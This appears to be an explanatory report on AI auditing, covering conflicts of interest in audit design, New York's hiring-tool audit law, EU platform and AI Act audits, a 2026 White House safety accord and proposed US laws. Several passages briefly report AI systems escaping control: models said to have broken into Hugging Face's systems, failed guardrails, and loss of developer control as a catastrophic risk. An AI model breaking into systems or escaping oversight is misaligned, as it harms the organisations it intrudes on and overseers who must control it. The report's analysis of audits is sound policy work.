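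A funder shouldn't demand wide adoption within a year, because that would give the project a reason to choose easy partners and to count downloads as users. One outside organisation that used the method twice, and paid for the second use itself, would be better evidence that the method is useful.

### When the funder has a stake in the method

Funders of an audit method can influence it by favouring research on the questions they want auditors to ask, without altering any results. The method may then leave out other questions. This is harder to spot than a biased audit, because no particular company gets an undeserved pass.

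PwC, which helped fund the Carnegie Mellon procedure, has an interest in it because it relies on interviews and document reviews, which accounting firms already do well. Kim and colleagues based the design on their review of existing tools, and there is no sign that PwC shaped it. NIST, which also funded the work, does not sell audits. A sceptical funder could still pay another group to compare the procedure with a technical test of the same systems, since the test might find as much for less money.

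Organisations that design audit methods can have a commercial interest in them even without an outside funder. Apollo, for example, intends to carry out the assessments it recommends. Women in AI's *Empowering Communities to Audit AI* (2025) announced a free guide for community groups written by Eticas, which sells audits. The guide explains how to investigate a system without inside access, for example by testing it with automated accounts and interviewing the people it affects. It may bring Eticas some customers, but it also helps people investigate systems without paying an auditor. Free and complete instructions are a fairly good safeguard against a designer's commercial interest, since anyone can use them or find their faults.

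AVERI's donors have more varied interests. They include Coefficient Giving, the non-profit Fathom, and the AI Underwriting Company, which insures against AI failures and writes standards for AI. As an insurer, the company has good reason to want a strict method, but it would also benefit if audits relied on its standards. People from Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company contributed to Brundage and colleagues' paper on frontier auditing, though the paper notes that listed contributors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

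AVERI's donors also include current and former employees of frontier AI companies. Brundage told Kahn that these are "people who know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That may well be true, and some of them probably take a professional risk by giving. But employees often own shares in their company, and those who do would benefit from a method whose audits large developers could pass easily and small ones could not afford, whatever their motives for donating.

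Organisations that study or evaluate AI draw the line in different places.

| Organisation | Rule on money from AI companies |
|---|---|
| AI Now Institute, a policy research group | No corporate funding |
| METR | No payment from AI companies and no donations from frontier companies' employees, but accepts free use of models |
| AVERI | No cash from frontier companies or their executives, but accepts donations from other employees and free use of models |
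| FAR.AI, a safety research group | At most 10 per cent of yearly revenue from for-profit AI developers |

AI Now Institute's rule is the easiest for outsiders to understand. FAR.AI's cap, set out in *We are committed to transparency*, is looser but includes a checkable number. AVERI says that no single donor provides a majority of its funding, but one donor could still provide 49 per cent. Publishing each donor's share would be more informative.

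A total ban on industry money would make audit methods harder to develop, because companies have most of the models and much of the expertise. AVERI took no payment for the Gemini test, but it still needed Google's engineers and computers. Brundage has suggested that companies could pay for audits but not choose the auditor, and a similar split could work for developing methods. Companies could pay for a pilot's computing time and staff, while a funder with no commercial interest chose the questions and paid for an independent test of the answers.

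## What legally required audits have achieved

Pilot projects are usually too small to show whether audits change how organisations behave. Laws that require audits provide better evidence, because they apply to organisations that would not have volunteered. Researchers had no comparison group for these laws, but they have counted the organisations that complied, read the published results and checked what the regulator did next.

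### New York's law on hiring tools

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to make companies audit commercial hiring algorithms for bias. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers tools that score, rank or classify people who apply for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and a summary of the results is on the employer's website. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it on them.

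The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and combinations of these. It does not cover age or disability. The auditor works out what share of each group the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most selected group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives the example of a CV-screening tool that selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7 per cent), the highest rate of any racial group, and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6 per cent). The impact ratio for Black applicants is therefore 0.436 / 0.517, or 0.84.

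The federal agencies that enforce US employment discrimination law generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In the city's second example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women get a high score only a third as often as the top groups. An employer could publish that ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

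Ratios for small groups are unreliable. In the CV example, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, provided they still report the group's size and selection rate. This is statistically sensible, but it means the audits provide the least information about the smallest groups.

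If a tool scores people rather than selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The required audit can therefore miss a disparity among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The two shares are equal, so the ratio between them is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the rate men do.

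### Who decides whether the law applies

In practice, each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies with the same CV ranker could therefore have different duties. A company that gives the ranking 60 per cent of the weight needs an audit, but one that weighs the ranking and a manager's opinion equally does not, unless it lets the ranking overrule the manager.

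In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested how much job seekers could learn under these rules. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, mostly from a list of companies that had hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking for an audit report and a notice to candidates.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit report | Published a notice |
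|---|---|---|---|
| With a job open in New York | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without one at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The study doesn't show that 95 per cent of these employers broke the law. An employer with no audit report may not use a hiring tool at all, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may also have put the report somewhere the students did not look. Employers can send notices by email, which the students could not see because they did not apply for any jobs. Other employers may be in breach, for instance because they use a covered tool and have never heard of the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that posts nothing is breaking the law.

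The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Another said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs but still used them elsewhere. Nobody knows whether that company's human recruiters are any fairer than the tools.

An employer with a bad result also has a reason to hide it. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts separately. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. If an employer thinks it has a 1 per cent chance of getting caught, its expected fine is at most about $5,500 a year. Publishing a low ratio could give evidence to somebody suing for discrimination, and the lawsuit could cost far more. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish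 it.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53 per cent of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8.

This result is reasonably compatible with the Cornell study, in which only 9 of 386 ratios were below 0.8, because the Cornell study counted individual ratios and the later study counted audits with at least one low ratio. The city's example audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and fourteen for combinations. If each ratio independently had the Cornell study's 2.3 per cent chance of being low, about 42 per cent of such audits would contain at least one low ratio. The comparison is rough, since real ratios are not independent and the later study had a larger sample. Because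 each audit contains so many ratios, a single low one is weak evidence of discrimination.

Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered those whose details were known. The city's example includes 250 such applicants. If all 250 were Black and the tool had rejected them, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 / 640, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.51. If the tool had instead selected all 250, the ratio would be 1.27.

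Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that it is unrealistic to put every unknown applicant in one group. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure dropped to 28 per cent, which is still too high for a published ratio of 0.84 to be reassuring.

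Some of the audits barely described the tool in use. An employer can rely on an audit that pools data from many companies, so readers often could not tell how much of the data came from that employer. The rules allow test data when there is too little real data, and one auditor used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores. In 54 per cent of the audits, at least one reported ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, as the rules require.

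Companies made strong claims despite these weaknesses. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening was "not influenced by any biases", but the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. Another firm stated in its audits whether a tool had "passed", and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which the firm had failed a tool.

The auditors had a lot of freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor can even leave out data from certain periods, as long as the report discloses this. The rules on independence are fairly loose. They bar anyone who helped to develop the tool, but someone who worked on a different product could leave the vendor and start auditing the tool within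 days.

### The Comptroller's test of the regulator

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed how New York City enforced its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the city's procedures and made test calls to its complaints line. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The city had received very few complaints and had not investigated why.

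The department had checked 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and where the company had posted the results. Several of these could belong to one company. The comparison doesn't cover employers that published nothing.

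Sources disagree about whether the department could have done more. Wright and colleagues say the law gives it no power to investigate without a complaint, whereas the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement. The Comptroller seems to be right, because the law lets the city go to court to correct any violation without requiring a complaint. But the law doesn't give inspectors an explicit right to examine a company's hiring software, which makes proactive enforcement harder.

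The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to follow up complaints properly and to ask for demonstrations of tools. It refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, the change most likely to reach silent employers. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and so benefits when employers expect stricter enforcement.

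Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division for investigations that rely on data. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them.

### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits that cover much more than New York's. The auditor checks whether a platform such as Facebook, YouTube or TikTok has met its legal obligations and kept any commitments it made under the Act. The EU adopted the Act after more than a decade of encouraging platforms to regulate themselves, including through a 2016 code on hate speech, as *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* describes.

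The auditor's overall opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) quotes the requirement that any opinion other than "positive" include specific measures for achieving compliance and a recommended timetable. This goes further than Local Law 144, which lets an auditor report a very poor ratio without recommending a remedy.

The number of negative opinions is a poor measure of how often platforms fail. A strict auditor will find more failures than a lenient one at the same company, and a negative opinion could be about anything from a missing form to a failure to protect children. Readers need to know how thorough each auditor was to interpret the opinions.

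*Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined four reports from the first round of audits, published in late 2024, including EY's audits of Facebook and Instagram and KPMG's audit of TikTok. It compared how the auditors tested compliance with three duties concerning algorithms, and criticised their methods as inconsistent and lacking in technical depth. It argued for more direct tests of how the algorithms behave. For example, an auditor could open accounts posing as 15-year-olds and record which advertisements they receive. If a platform's policy against using children's data to target advertisements wasn't working, this test would reveal it, but reading the policy would not.

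Auditors could also sample the content itself. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) considers how they might combine sampling with a legal analysis of the posts. If illegal posts are rare, a random sample may contain none, so an auditor checking whether moderators make the right decisions would do better to sample posts that users have reported.

The rules do give auditors a reason to look harder at weak platforms. *Addressing the regulatory gap* describes a draft under which they must consider the risk that a platform breaks a rule in the first place, the risk that its own controls miss this, and the risk that the auditor misses it too. Accountants often multiply such risks. If the first is 40 per cent and the second is 50 per cent, an auditor who wants at most a 5 per cent chance of an undetected breach can afford to miss only a quarter of the breaches that get past the platform's controls:

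0.40 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.05

These numbers are invented. An auditor who trusts a platform's controls too readily could justify doing very little work. The platform also hires and pays its auditor, so *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) classes the Act's "independent" auditors as internal.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to show that the systems meet its rules before selling them, but it lets most providers of stand-alone systems do the assessment themselves, without an outside assessor.

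| System | Who assesses it, under the 2024 text | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for hiring, education, credit and most other stand-alone high-risk uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it fully applies the EU's official technical standards; otherwise an approved outside body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, which is often an outside body for riskier products | 2 August 2028 |

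The dates come from an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties for stand-alone systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the EU rushed the amendment through so the delay would take effect before then. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes that the amendment also clarified the Act's scope and simplified some requirements, so providers should check the current text before relying on the 2024 division of work.

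*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, lists duties that started on 2 December 2026, none of which is an audit requirement. They are new prohibitions and a duty on providers of older systems that generate text, images, sound or video to meet the Act's transparency rules.

A hiring tool would need an independent auditor in New York but usually not in the EU. The EU assessment covers more, including data quality, documentation and human oversight, so it isn't clear which law protects applicants better. The EU's duties for high-risk systems have not yet begun, so there is no evidence of their effects.

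General-purpose models have separate rules, which have applied since August 2025. Providers of the most powerful models must evaluate them and try to make them misbehave, but the Act does not require an outsider to do this. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply, and those that sign are generally expected to have independent external evaluations. There are exceptions if the model is at least as safe as one the company has already assessed, or if the company has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies little reason to help train more of them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendment gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, which could make these exceptions harder to abuse.

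### Audits that led to change

Birhane and colleagues argue that AI audits seldom lead to accountability, meaning consequences such as a redesign, a recall, a ban or a new policy. They collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and looked at examples from journalism, government, law firms, consultancies, companies and campaign groups. Only some of the audits had such consequences. Academics often published their findings without demanding specific changes, and consultancies mostly worked for the companies they audited.

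The paper gives no success rate and includes the caveat that the effects of academic work often appear years later. Its examples from outside academia were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how often such audits succeed, but they are useful for working out what the successful ones had in common.

Foxglove, a non-profit law firm, helped force the British government to abandon an algorithm that had graded school-leavers' exams and to stop using another that sorted visa applications. Foxglove could take the government to court, and it was working for the people the systems had harmed. Microsoft withdrew a dataset of celebrities' faces after the Financial Times investigated it. *Gender Shades*, an academic audit of commercial face analysis products, led to improvements in those products. The newspaper and the academics could not fine the companies, but they named them publicly.

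These cases support a slightly weaker version of the argument, that an audit needs consequences but not necessarily legal ones. Bad publicity can be enough if the company is famous and the fault is easy to understand. It is unlikely to work on a mid-sized employer whose audit contains 23 ratios that hardly anyone will read, so a legal penalty matters more for such companies. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) mentions the UK data protection regulator's fine on TikTok for misusing children's data, a case in which the regulator could both investigate and impose the penalty.

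Birhane and colleagues also discuss "audit-washing", in which a company uses an audit to appear accountable while changing nothing. The hiring tool that "passed" its audit with most applicants' details missing is a plausible example. A weak legal requirement can make this worse, because the company can also say it has complied with the law.

### What to put in a law

The evidence most strongly supports making it clear when an audit is required. A law could cover every tool that ranks or scores job applicants, however much weight the employer gives the result, and require employers that claim an exemption to file a one-page explanation. A regulator could then treat any employer that provides neither an audit nor an explanation as breaking the law. Companies with harmless tools would have some paperwork, but far less than an audit would involve.

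Audits also need to be published in one place. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public register, a standard format that computers can read, and a ban on overwriting old audits. They saw employers replace the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address, which prevents anyone from checking whether the tool has improved. A register would have saved most of the hundreds of hours they spent searching.

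The Comptroller's review makes a good case for having the regulator choose companies at random and repeat part of their audits instead of waiting for complaints, because rejected applicants rarely know that an algorithm was involved, let alone that its audit was defective. The penalty for hiding an audit should also exceed what an employer could expect to save by hiding it, though a larger fine would achieve little if nobody checks.

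The case for a legal right of access is plausible but rests on less evidence. Local Law 144 places its duties on employers, but most of them rent their tools from vendors that hold the training data and control the software. Wright and colleagues note that the employer's auditor typically cannot access either. A law requiring vendors to cooperate would fix this, but a city may lack the power to regulate companies based elsewhere.

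It is harder to say whether a law should set a pass mark. Without one, an employer can publish an alarming ratio and keep using the tool. But vendors could respond to a pass mark by adjusting their tools until every ratio was just above 0.8, and auditors would have more reason to choose data that gives the desired result. It might be safer to require employers with a low ratio to investigate and either fix the tool or explain publicly why it is still justified.

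Nobody has shown that Local Law 144 made hiring in New York fairer or less fair. Wright and colleagues think its design makes this impossible to find out, since researchers don't know which employers use the tools it covers. A future law could avoid the problem by requiring every tool to be registered a year before the first audits are due, which would give researchers a baseline.

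## How governments, companies and insurers are adopting audits

New York City requires employers to get their hiring tools audited, but the US government has relied on promises from the companies that build the most powerful models. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from six of these companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of any kind. The six companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which reports from December list as SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft have also published safety frameworks, but neither signed the accord.

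### Four layers and five dates

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls and checks. On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed dates for these layers.

| Layer | What the company should do | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop them from getting into other systems in unintended ways | Publish a roadmap by 31 December; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
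| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December |
| Independent committee of the board | Receive reports from everyone above and make sure the company acts on them | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The design is sensible, because each layer checks the ones before it and the last can overrule managers. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. A team that reported to an independent board committee could at least have taken those concerns to the committee.

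The controls themselves are less new. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices, and that such guardrails do not always work, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. The accord is most useful where it adds people to check whether the controls work.

### An auditor hired before there is anything to audit

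Companies must hire an auditor by 31 December but have until 31 January to set minimum standards for their controls, so the auditor may start work without audit criteria. The board committee is also supposed to review compliance by 31 January. Brundage and colleagues expect even the most basic frontier audit, AAL-1, to take a few weeks to a few months. An auditor hired on 31 December would have 31 days before the board's deadline, so the first board reviews will probably rely on what the company's own staff report.

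Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Faisal (2026) adds in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that companies have no deadline for putting the safeguards fully into practice, and that the "critical areas" the controls must cover are undefined. A company could therefore meet all five dates with a new team, a signed contract, a roadmap, a document and a meeting, without a finished audit or fully working safeguards.

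The auditor's job also changed between September and December. Under the accord, the auditor would assess whether the controls work. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies are to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". If an outside firm watches the models every day, it becomes one of the controls, and someone else has to check whether its monitoring works. The change may just be loose drafting, but each company's contract should specify which job its auditor has.

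A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. The accord created no new legal requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". When he listed the agencies that would deal with people who misuse models, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive the public. If a signatory hired no auditor, the most likely consequence would be bad publicity.

### Who counts as an independent auditor

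The accord names no auditors, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) noted the day after the signing. The December commitments, as reported by The Jerusalem Post, name none either. Some signatories already have outside assessors. Anthropic's include Accenture and METR, and OpenAI chose four in November. The accord does not prevent a company from counting such an arrangement as its external audit, even if the assessor is a large customer or examines only one narrow question.

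Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity and AI. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), she says the accord has a critical gap because it requires independent assessments without defining who is qualified to do them, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep their promise under the accord with assessments that differ enormously in rigour. One might hire a firm that helped to design its controls, agree a narrow scope and publish a favourable report, which customers could mistake for a judgement on the whole system.

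Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of assessors' work. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, as her article discloses, so it would probably gain from rules that favour accredited firms. Badly written rules could also exclude a small non-profit like METR, which has found real weaknesses in a developer's monitoring. But Desai thinks the work needs both people who understand how models behave and people who know how to examine controls, and that neither background is enough for every part of it.

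Her criticism is correct whatever her motives, and anyone can check it against two pages of text. The signatories could address much of it themselves, since they also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. But they would then be writing the rules for their own auditors, so someone outside the industry should have the final say on what independence means.

### The case for a pledge

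Speed is the best argument for a voluntary accord. The deadline for hiring auditors came 93 days after the signing. Congress, by contrast, is at an impasse on AI, and Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson described consensus as "elusive".

A law might also entrench a bad method. New York's hiring law specifies exactly which ratios auditors must calculate, and the result is often uninformative. Nobody yet knows the best way to audit a frontier developer, so letting six companies try different approaches first has some merit. The accord, which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called "a start", says that turning its commitments into law may eventually make sense.

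The accord also commits some signatories to more than they had promised before. Stelling and colleagues gave several of the companies' safety frameworks little or no credit for commitments to internal or external audits, but all six companies have now agreed to both.

Trump himself made a weaker argument when he told reporters that it is very hard for outsiders to get into these models because they are so complex. If that complexity ruled out government inspectors, it would also rule out the accord's external auditors. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that outsiders can learn a lot about a developer if they have enough time and access.

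Companies can also abandon a pledge. xAI weakened its safety framework within six months, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A credible threat of legislation might discourage companies from weakening or abandoning the accord, but Trump opposes federal legislation.

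For now, the accord creates demand for an auditor by a certain date, which favours quick, cheap audits. A company that chooses a thorough auditor pays more, discloses more confidential information and risks worse findings, while a rival with a lenient auditor can claim to have kept the same promise. The simplest remedy would be for every signatory to publish its auditor's name, scope, access and fee, so that outsiders could at least distinguish thorough audits from lenient ones.

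### Proposals for a federal law

The most detailed American proposal for compulsory audits is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June 2026 discussion draft by US Representatives Obernolte and Trahan (2026). Only a licensed "independent verification organization" could carry out the audits. It would check whether a developer had complied with the Act's rules on transparency and audits, and whether the developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and repairs were adequate. The second task matters more, because a developer can fully follow a safety framework that is inadequate.

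The draft defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a company that has started training such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $50 million in the previous year. If that revenue was above $500 million, the company is a large frontier developer. These thresholds are easy to check, but a company that trained an equally dangerous model with less computing power would not be covered.

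The audits concern catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The harm has to come about in one of three ways:

- the model helps somebody make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with assistance that is not publicly available
- the model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
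- the model escapes the control of its developer or user.

An attack on a power grid in which a criminal directed a model step by step would seem to fall outside all three, since a human would be overseeing it. Brundage and colleagues put this kind of misuse in their first category of risk, but an audit that followed the draft's definition closely could miss it.

The pass mark is a bigger problem, because a developer can meet it without taking precautions that are well worth their cost. Precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its expected catastrophic harm. Suppose a model is expected to bring $30 billion in benefits and has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The expected cost of the disaster is $10 billion, so the model passes. Now suppose that better security costing $50 million would cut the chance to one in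 10,000. The expected cost would fall by $9 billion, but the developer would not need the extra security to pass.

The auditor would also have to estimate a model's benefits, which is a job for an economist, and the developer would probably supply the forecasts. A better test would require a developer to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. An auditor could then examine one precaution at a time, though the estimates would still be rough.

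The draft's best feature is that a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would analyse the audit reports and use them to develop guidelines. A body outside the industry could then compare audits of several developers and notice if one auditor kept approving practices that others criticised. New York's regulator missed most of the potential violations in the audits it checked, so the centre would need enough expert staff to do better.

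Anthropic has circulated a rival bill in Congress. Under the bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026).

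| Proposal | Who would check the developer | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An auditor or evaluator hired by the developer | Nothing specified for a missed date |
| Draft Great American AI Act | A licensed verification organisation | Analyse the audit reports |
| Anthropic's bill | Evaluators without a licence | Block a model after convincing a court of imminent catastrophic risk |
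| Amodei's outline | Outside testers, and evaluators inside the company | Block risky training |

Amodei also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This could help audits as much as any rule about auditors, because a careful audit is of little use if the company has moved on to a newer model before it ends. Two or three months is long enough for an AAL-1 audit, and possibly for a deeper look at one or two claims.

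Licensing is the provision most likely to prevent very cheap audits, because an auditor could lose its licence for approving a dangerous company. But if developers could choose among licensed auditors, they would still have a reason to pick the most lenient one. A law would be more rigorous if it combined the draft Act's licences with the power in Amodei's outline to stop a dangerous training run.

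#### State laws

California's law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, but does not require them to hire any. Developers can use the disclosure to publicise a serious audit, but they can also comply by saying they had none. Duball reports that state legislatures have concentrated on narrower subjects, such as chatbots and automated decisions.

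The draft Great American AI Act has a section on the "federalization" of state laws that regulate the development of models. If the Act replaced those laws, developers would face one set of rules, which could be stricter or weaker than what the states would have passed. The section probably wouldn't cover New York City's rules on hiring tools, because they regulate how employers use AI rather than how developers build it.

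### Britain's attempt to train better auditors

The UK government has mostly tried to improve the supply of auditors. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, proposed bringing together organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics for auditors, a list of the skills they need, and guidance on what information they should see. These would be steps towards certifying individual auditors. The government also announced an £11 million fund for new audit tools.

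Certifying individual auditors could help the landlords who want the repair assistant audited, because they can't tell whether a candidate is able to test a language model. But the roadmap doesn't require anyone to hire an auditor. If customers don't ask for good audits, people with these skills may find better-paid work at the companies they were meant to audit.

In September 2026, the government published its *AI Risk Management Toolkit* for public bodies. It recommends a team led by an AI governance officer, with members from fields such as data science, law and security. The team identifies the risks of its own project, scores them and decides what to do about them. The department's board should ideally approve how much risk is acceptable. This is good management, but it is self-assessment by a team with an obvious interest in its project going ahead.

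Someone outside the team also needs to review the scores. The toolkit gives a likelihood score of 1 to any event with less than a 5 per cent chance. A 4 per cent chance of a catastrophe therefore gets the same score as a one in a million chance, although it is 40,000 times as likely. An auditor should ask for the estimated probability wherever a severe impact has a likelihood score of 1.

The guidance encourages departments to keep a central log of AI risks and share it with the Government Digital Service. If they do, the government could see which risks recur and have auditors examine those first. The toolkit also covers products that departments buy and includes questions about suppliers' contracts. A department could also make an outside audit a condition of the contract. This would help British auditors more than another voluntary code would, because suppliers would lose sales without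 an audit.

### What a certificate does for a sale

Private buyers can already set such conditions. A company choosing an AI agent has little time to investigate each supplier, so a recognised certificate saves work for both sides. The best-known attempt to provide one for agents is AIUC-1, a standard the AI Underwriting Company released in 2025. According to Deutscher, the company developed it with input from several prominent AI companies and more than 250 Fortune 500 executives. These contributors mostly sell or buy AI, so the standard probably reflects buyers' concerns better than those of other people the agents affect, such as a tenant with a gas leak.

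AIUC-1 has requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and effects on society. In autumn 2026, the AI Underwriting Company and the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, announced that they would pair AIUC-1 with SOC 2. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant reports on a company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. Many business customers already ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report.

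SOC 2 and AIUC-1 cover different faults. At the repair company, an accountant doing a SOC 2 examination might check whether engineers lose their access when they leave, while a tester working to AIUC-1 might try to trick the assistant into paying an unconfirmed refund. The accountant would be unlikely to find the refund fault, and the tester could easily miss the access fault. Buyers should ask for a Type II SOC 2 report, which covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months, because a Type I report covers only their design.

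Desai notes that the joint offering includes retesting the agents every quarter. If a fault is equally likely to appear on any day, and the next test is certain to find it, it will go undetected for an average of about six weeks with quarterly tests, compared with six months with a yearly audit. Even so, the repair company makes about 250 changes to its assistant in a quarter. A change of language model should prompt a new test immediately, regardless of the schedule.

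Whether certificates lead to rigorous audits depends on what buyers check. Suppose a large landlord will buy only a certified AI assistant, and the contract is worth £150,000 a year to the company selling it. One auditor charges £60,000, tests the assistant on hundreds of messages about gas leaks and may delay the launch. Another charges £15,000 and tests it on twenty messages of all kinds. If the landlord asks only whether the assistant has a certificate, the company saves £45,000 by choosing the second auditor and may avoid an embarrassing result.

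Suppliers have less reason to choose the cheap audit if the landlord asks for the full report and rejects any supplier that hasn't tested dangerous messages separately. Desai wants buyers to check who the assessor is, what expertise they have, and which safeguards the assessment covered and excluded. A standard can spare each buyer this work, but only if it sets a minimum number of tests and the organisation behind it is willing to refuse certificates. Because refusals cost that organisation money, it would be useful to publish the share of applicants that fail.

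### What an insurer has to lose

The UK government's toolkit lists transferring some of the liability to another party as one way to treat a risk. Insurers take on liability as their business and, unlike most readers of an audit, lose money when the audit is wrong.

Prickett (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI raises liability and insurance questions for developers and deployers* that insurers expect claims worth millions of dollars if people sue AI developers over their systems' wrongdoing. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and the plaintiffs argue that the company cannot excuse itself by saying the AI acted on its own. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it is unclear which laws apply.

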